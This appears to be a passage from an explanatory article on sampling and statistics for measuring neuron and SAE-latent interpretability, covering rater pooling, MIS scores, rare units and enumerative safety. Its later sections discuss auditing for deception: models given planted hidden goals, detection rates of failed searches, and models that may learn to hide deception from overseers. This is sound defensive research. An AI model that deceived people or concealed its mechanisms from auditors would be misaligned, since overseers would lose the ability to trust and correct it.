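Importance sampling reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer labels, in a simulation and with real raters. A version that used only the neuron's activations, without SigLIP, did less well but much better than uniform sampling. The test with real raters covered only five neurons, chosen for their clear concepts, such as "lizard", so the reduction may differ for vaguer explanations.

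The weights make raters' mistakes more damaging. In the team's test, raters made errors about 13% of the time. If one rater labels each image in the example, about six of the 45 images without a lizard will get a wrong "yes". Each has a weight of 2, so the estimated share of lizard images rises from 0.1% to about 13%.

### Pooling the ratings

To limit the effect of rater errors, the team used Bayes' rule to turn several ratings of an image into a probability that the concept is present. The calculation uses a prior probability and assumes that each rater is wrong 13% of the time, independently of the others. With a prior of 1%, two "yes" answers raise the probability to only about 31%, whereas a majority vote would have counted the image as a definite "yes". The probability is this low because an image that lacks the concept and gets two mistaken "yes" answers (about 1.7%) is more than twice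 as likely as an image that has the concept and gets two correct ones (about 0.8%).

The team tried a fixed prior of 1% for every image and a prior set to SigLIP's estimate for each image. The SigLIP prior reduced the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy about fivefold. With the fixed prior, Bayes' rule did only about as well as a majority vote, so most of the reduction comes from SigLIP's estimates rather than from how the ratings are combined.

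The main study tested five methods of writing explanations on 100 random neurons in each of two models, for a total of 1,000 explanations. Two raters labelled 90 images for each explanation at 0.4 cents per label, so each explanation cost 72 cents and the whole study cost $720. The team estimates that it would otherwise have cost $108,000. This is the actual cost multiplied by the two savings factors, 30 and 5, so it is the estimated cost of reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and simple pooling. Having three people label every image for all 1,000 explanations would have cost about $600,000.

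Better sampling of images makes each neuron's score more accurate, but doesn't reduce the error from testing only 100 neurons. The published standard errors for ResNet-50 imply that scores varied between neurons with a standard deviation of roughly 0.11. Based on the five-neuron test, the team expected an error of about 16% in each correlation, or around 0.03 for a typical score, so noise in the ratings probably accounted for no more than about a tenth of the variance. By this rough estimate, testing twice as many neurons with half as many labels each would have lowered the standard errors by about a quarter for the same payment to raters. It would also have meant paying for more explanations, which cost $65 to $116 per 100 neurons with MAIA, the most expensive method.

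The study also collected nearly everything a regression estimator needs. It had SigLIP-based scores for all 2,048 neurons in the ResNet-50 layer and all 3,072 in the other model's layer for every method except MAIA, and human scores for a random 100 in each. It reported the two sets separately, and comparing them shows that the correction from SigLIP to human scores has to be estimated separately for each method. In ResNet-50, the method called Linear Explanations averaged 0.241 with SigLIP and 0.178 with people (using the fixed prior), while Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a language model, averaged 0.153 and 0.158. Applying the first method's gap to the second would have made the second look much worse than people rated it.

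### When both scores have the same flaw

All these methods treat the human score as the truth. If the human test is flawed and the machine score shares the flaw, the two will correlate well and the corrected average will have a small standard error, even though it estimates a flawed measure of interpretability.

People can sometimes find the answer to a 2-AFC task by elimination, and the MIS shares this known flaw. Suppose a unit's strongly activating images have nothing in common, so the positive query is equally similar to both sets of references and Δ⁺ is 0. Suppose its weakly activating images all show corn, so the negative query is much more similar to the negative references and Δ⁻ is −0.25. The difference is 0.25, which gives an MIS of 0.83 with the scaling from the earlier worked example. The unit gets a good score even though nobody could tell what activates it. A person would probably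 do well on it too, so this unit would raise the correlation between the MIS and human scores.

A second problem is that both scores use only the extremes of a unit's activations. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) applied two sanity checks to 18 ways of scoring explanations. One check randomly removes half of the images from a concept's list, as if the explanation were too narrow, and the other adds images that don't belong, as if it were too broad. A sound measure should fall in both cases. Only five, including ordinary correlation, passed both checks. They classify the 2-AFC task as approximately a version of AUC, which failed. The task involves no written explanation, so the result doesn't transfer exactly, but it supports the concern that a participant with too broad or too narrow an idea of the unit can still do well. The MIS uses equally extreme images,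 so correcting it with 2-AFC answers can't remove this weakness.

Using a machine to choose what people judge is safer than using it to change their judgments. In the crowd-sourced study, SigLIP did both. The weights correct, on average, for its influence on which images people saw, although an image that SigLIP wrongly scores as irrelevant can get a very large weight if it is drawn. Nothing corrects for its influence as a prior. Replacing the fixed prior with SigLIP's estimates raised the average score of all five methods in both models. Linear Explanations, which won the comparison, gained the most, about 0.06 on average, compared with 0.016 for Describe-and-Dissect. Its explanations had been written with SigLIP's help, so the prior may have biased the comparison towards them.

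Oikarinen and colleagues also reported results with the fixed prior. Linear Explanations still came first in both models, but it led the second-best method by only 0.021 and 0.028. If the methods' errors were independent, the standard errors of these leads would be about 0.017 and 0.024, so neither lead would be significant. The methods explained the same neurons, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison might give a clearer result.

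To address the elimination problem, researchers could calculate a second MIS for every unit after replacing its strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, as Colin and colleagues did with people. This would show which units score high because of elimination, without collecting human answers. Testing a small human sample under both conditions could then help correct the automated estimate of the difference between the two scores. That difference is closer to what most readers mean by interpretability.

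## What can a sample say about the least interpretable and the rare units?

Even a very precise average doesn't reveal how many of a network's units are close to unintelligible. The table shows three invented networks, each with a mean score of 0.80 in the 2-AFC task.

| Network | Scores of its units | Standard deviation | Median | 5th percentile | Share below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% at 0.75, 50% at 0.80, 25% at 0.85 | 0.035 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0% |
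| B | 20% at 0.52, 80% at 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 20% |
| C | 50% at 0.66, 50% at 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0% |

One unit in five is almost at chance in network B, but none is in network A. The median would be more misleading than the mean, because B has the highest median of the three networks. The standard deviation differs between A and B, but it is the same for B and C.

### Comparing networks by their worst units

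Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the models in the MIS census by the 5th percentile of their unit scores to compare their worst units, because a model's lowest score may come from a single outlier. The models' averages differed by only about 0.11, but their 5th percentiles range from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. In the lowest-ranked models, about one unit in 20 therefore scores at or near chance.

The order of the nine models that people had tested barely changes. Judging by the labels in the two plots, only ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained version swap places.

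Because the census scored every unit, it could compare low percentiles precisely. A random sample large enough to estimate a mean can be far too small to estimate a low percentile. In a sample of 84 units, about four fall below the network's true 5th percentile, and a 95% interval for that percentile runs from the lowest score in the sample to the ninth-lowest. With 840 units, the interval runs from about the 30th-lowest score to the 55th-lowest.

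Besides the mean, researchers should report the share of units below a threshold, a low percentile and a plot of all the scores. The share is the easiest to understand, but researchers should choose the threshold before they see the scores. The share also needs a confidence interval. If 8 of 84 units score below 0.60, the share is 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 18%. Publishing the individual scores lets readers apply a different threshold.

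### Bad units and unlucky ones

Noise in the scores usually makes the low end of the distribution look heavier than it is. For example, a team might test 840 of a network's units with 30 answers each and flag those that score 0.60 or less. If 5% of the network's units have a true score of 0.55 and the rest have 0.75, the team will flag about 32 of the 42 bad units, but also about 40 of the 798 ordinary ones. The share of bad units will seem to be almost 9%, and more than half of the flagged units will be ordinary ones that scored low by chance.

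Retesting the flagged units separates the bad ones from the ordinary ones. With 100 new answers each, the bad units would score around 0.55 and the ordinary ones around 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.05. This takes about 7,300 answers, compared with 84,000 for retesting all 840 units. The team should use only the new scores for the flagged units, and should also retest a random sample of the unflagged ones, since the first test missed about ten bad units by chance.

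An automated score such as the MIS can be used for a first round of flagging the units that are hardest to interpret. A random sample of 84 GoogLeNet units would contain, on average, only half a unit from the 42 flagged this way.

### When the sample contains none

A sample may contain no bad units even if the network has some. If a share *q* of the network's units is bad, the chance that *k* random units include none of them is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. For 84 units, this chance falls to 5% when *q* is 3.5%, so a team that finds no bad units among 84 can be 95% confident only that they make up less than 3.5% of the network. This upper limit is approximately 3/*k*. In GoogLeNet, 3.5% could still be about 245 units.

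| Share of all units | Chance that 84 units include one | Chance that 1,000 units include one | Units needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.7% | almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 57% | almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 0.08% | 1% | about 300,000 |

These figures hold only if the test detects every bad unit in the sample. In the example above, with 30 answers, the test detects only 77% of the units with a true score of 0.55, which raises the upper limit for a sample of 84 units from 3.5% to 4.6%. The figures also require a simple random sample. If researchers draw layers with equal probability, as in the nine-model experiment, the limit applies to the average layer instead of the whole network.

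The same arithmetic applies to any rare kind of unit, including kinds that are easy to understand. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE has 34 million latents, so a kind that makes up one in 100,000 of them has about 340 members. A random sample of 1,000 latents would miss all 340 about 99% of the time. A particular latent, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, has about a 1 in 34,000 chance of being in the sample. Researchers would have to sample 95% of the latents to have a 95% chance of including it.

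### Enumerative safety

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to show that a model is safe by studying its units. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, noted that machine learning usually deals with expected values, but safety requires claims such as "a model will never lie". A single dangerous mechanism makes such a claim false, however well people understand the average unit. Olah suggested that researchers might be able to cover everything a model does by enumerating a complete set of features, but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

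*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" called enumerative safety, which it traces to work that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. Researchers would explain a model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features, and this explanation would guarantee that the model would not behave dangerously, for example by deceiving people.

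Templeton and colleagues later stated that their latents were an incomplete set of features, even for the single layer they studied. They also found that the rarer a concept is, the larger an SAE has to be to contain a latent for it. The missing features are therefore likely to be rare ones, and even testing every latent would not reveal them, because the SAE has no latents for them.

The explanations would also have to be almost free of errors. About 12 million latents of the largest SAE were active on the researchers' sample of text. If 99.9% of their explanations were correct, about 12,000 would still be wrong. Barez and colleagues propose that experts check a random sample of automated explanations, for example 5%. This is a good way to estimate the error rate, but a 5% sample would miss any particular wrong explanation 95% of the time. Even if the experts found no errors in it, the whole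 list could contain up to 58 wrong explanations at 95% confidence, however long the list is.

Even a list of correctly explained latents would not be a guarantee, because behaviour depends on how the latents work together. A model that can follow a story about a liar probably has latents for lying. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Conversely, Barez and colleagues point out that latents with harmless descriptions can contribute to deception. Researchers would therefore also have to understand the connections between latents.

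Such explanations are hard to get right even for simple tasks. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. In 2023, one team published an explanation of the algorithm these networks learn. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

### Searching instead of sampling

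Researchers who are worried about specific features can look for them directly instead of sampling units. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish finding the roles of a network's components, as enumeration does, from finding components for given roles, as targeted search does. A targeted search doesn't need a representative sample, because its purpose isn't to describe the typical unit.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) states that typical features "are not of particular interest" and describes a quick way to find relevant ones:

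1. The researchers write a prompt and choose two sets of possible next tokens, one that fits the behaviour of interest and one that doesn't.
2. They calculate how the model's preference for the first set over the second would change if each latent's activation changed slightly. This is the gradient.
3. They multiply each latent's gradient by its activation, sort the latents by the result and inspect those at the top.

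The researchers tried this on an SAE for GPT-2 with 131,072 latents and quickly found latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children. When they set the profanity latent to negative values, the model swore much less, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. A random sample of 1,000 latents would have had less than a 1% chance of including the profanity latent, so search is the better way to show that such a latent exists.

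The last step, changing the latent to see what happens, is important because, as Olah warns, researchers who start from a plausible hypothesis can easily find illusory evidence for it. For example, a layer of an image model may detect snouts, fur and eyes but not yet whole dog heads. A simple classifier trained on that layer can still predict dog heads very accurately, so researchers could wrongly conclude that the layer has a dog-head detector.

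A failed search is harder to interpret. The GPT-2 search can only find latents that are active on the prompt, because an inactive latent gets a score of zero. This SAE has 32 active latents per token, so a 20-token prompt activates at most 640 latents, or 0.5% of the total. The search is fast because it ignores the rest, but it would also miss a latent that activates only in circumstances nobody thought to include in a prompt. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that interpretability may detect deception but cannot certify that a model is free of it.

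How reassuring a failed search is depends on its detection rate, the probability that it would have found the target if the target existed. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a mechanism for deception, and its search never raises false alarms. If the detection rate is 90%, a failed search lowers that chance to 1.1%. If the rate is 50%, the chance falls only to 5.3%. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in those computations or the rest, the detection rate is at most 30%, and the same 10% chance falls no lower than 7.2%.

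Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state what they examined. For example, they could report that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of claiming that none exists. This is good advice, but coverage only sets an upper limit on the detection rate, because researchers can examine a component and still fail to recognise what it does.

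Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting targets. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and teams that did not know the goal tried to discover it. But one model is a very small sample, and the arithmetic of finding none also applies to missed targets. If a method found the hidden goal in all of 10 such models, its detection rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at least 95%, at the same confidence, would take 59 successes in 59 models.

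Even then, the rate would apply only to targets like the planted ones. A goal that developed during ordinary training might be harder to find than one that researchers planted. The rate could also fall over time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that detecting deception without removing the traits behind it may select for models that hide it better.

A random sample can help estimate what share of the relevant latents a search of written explanations would find. Suppose 20% of randomly drawn latents have explanations that don't describe what they respond to. If relevant latents are explained as well as the average latent, searching the explanations for words like "deception" would probably miss at least 20% of them. Relevant latents may be active less often and be harder to explain than average, and the search would then miss more. To check this, researchers could draw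 a separate random sample from the rarely active latents and test their explanations on new text.
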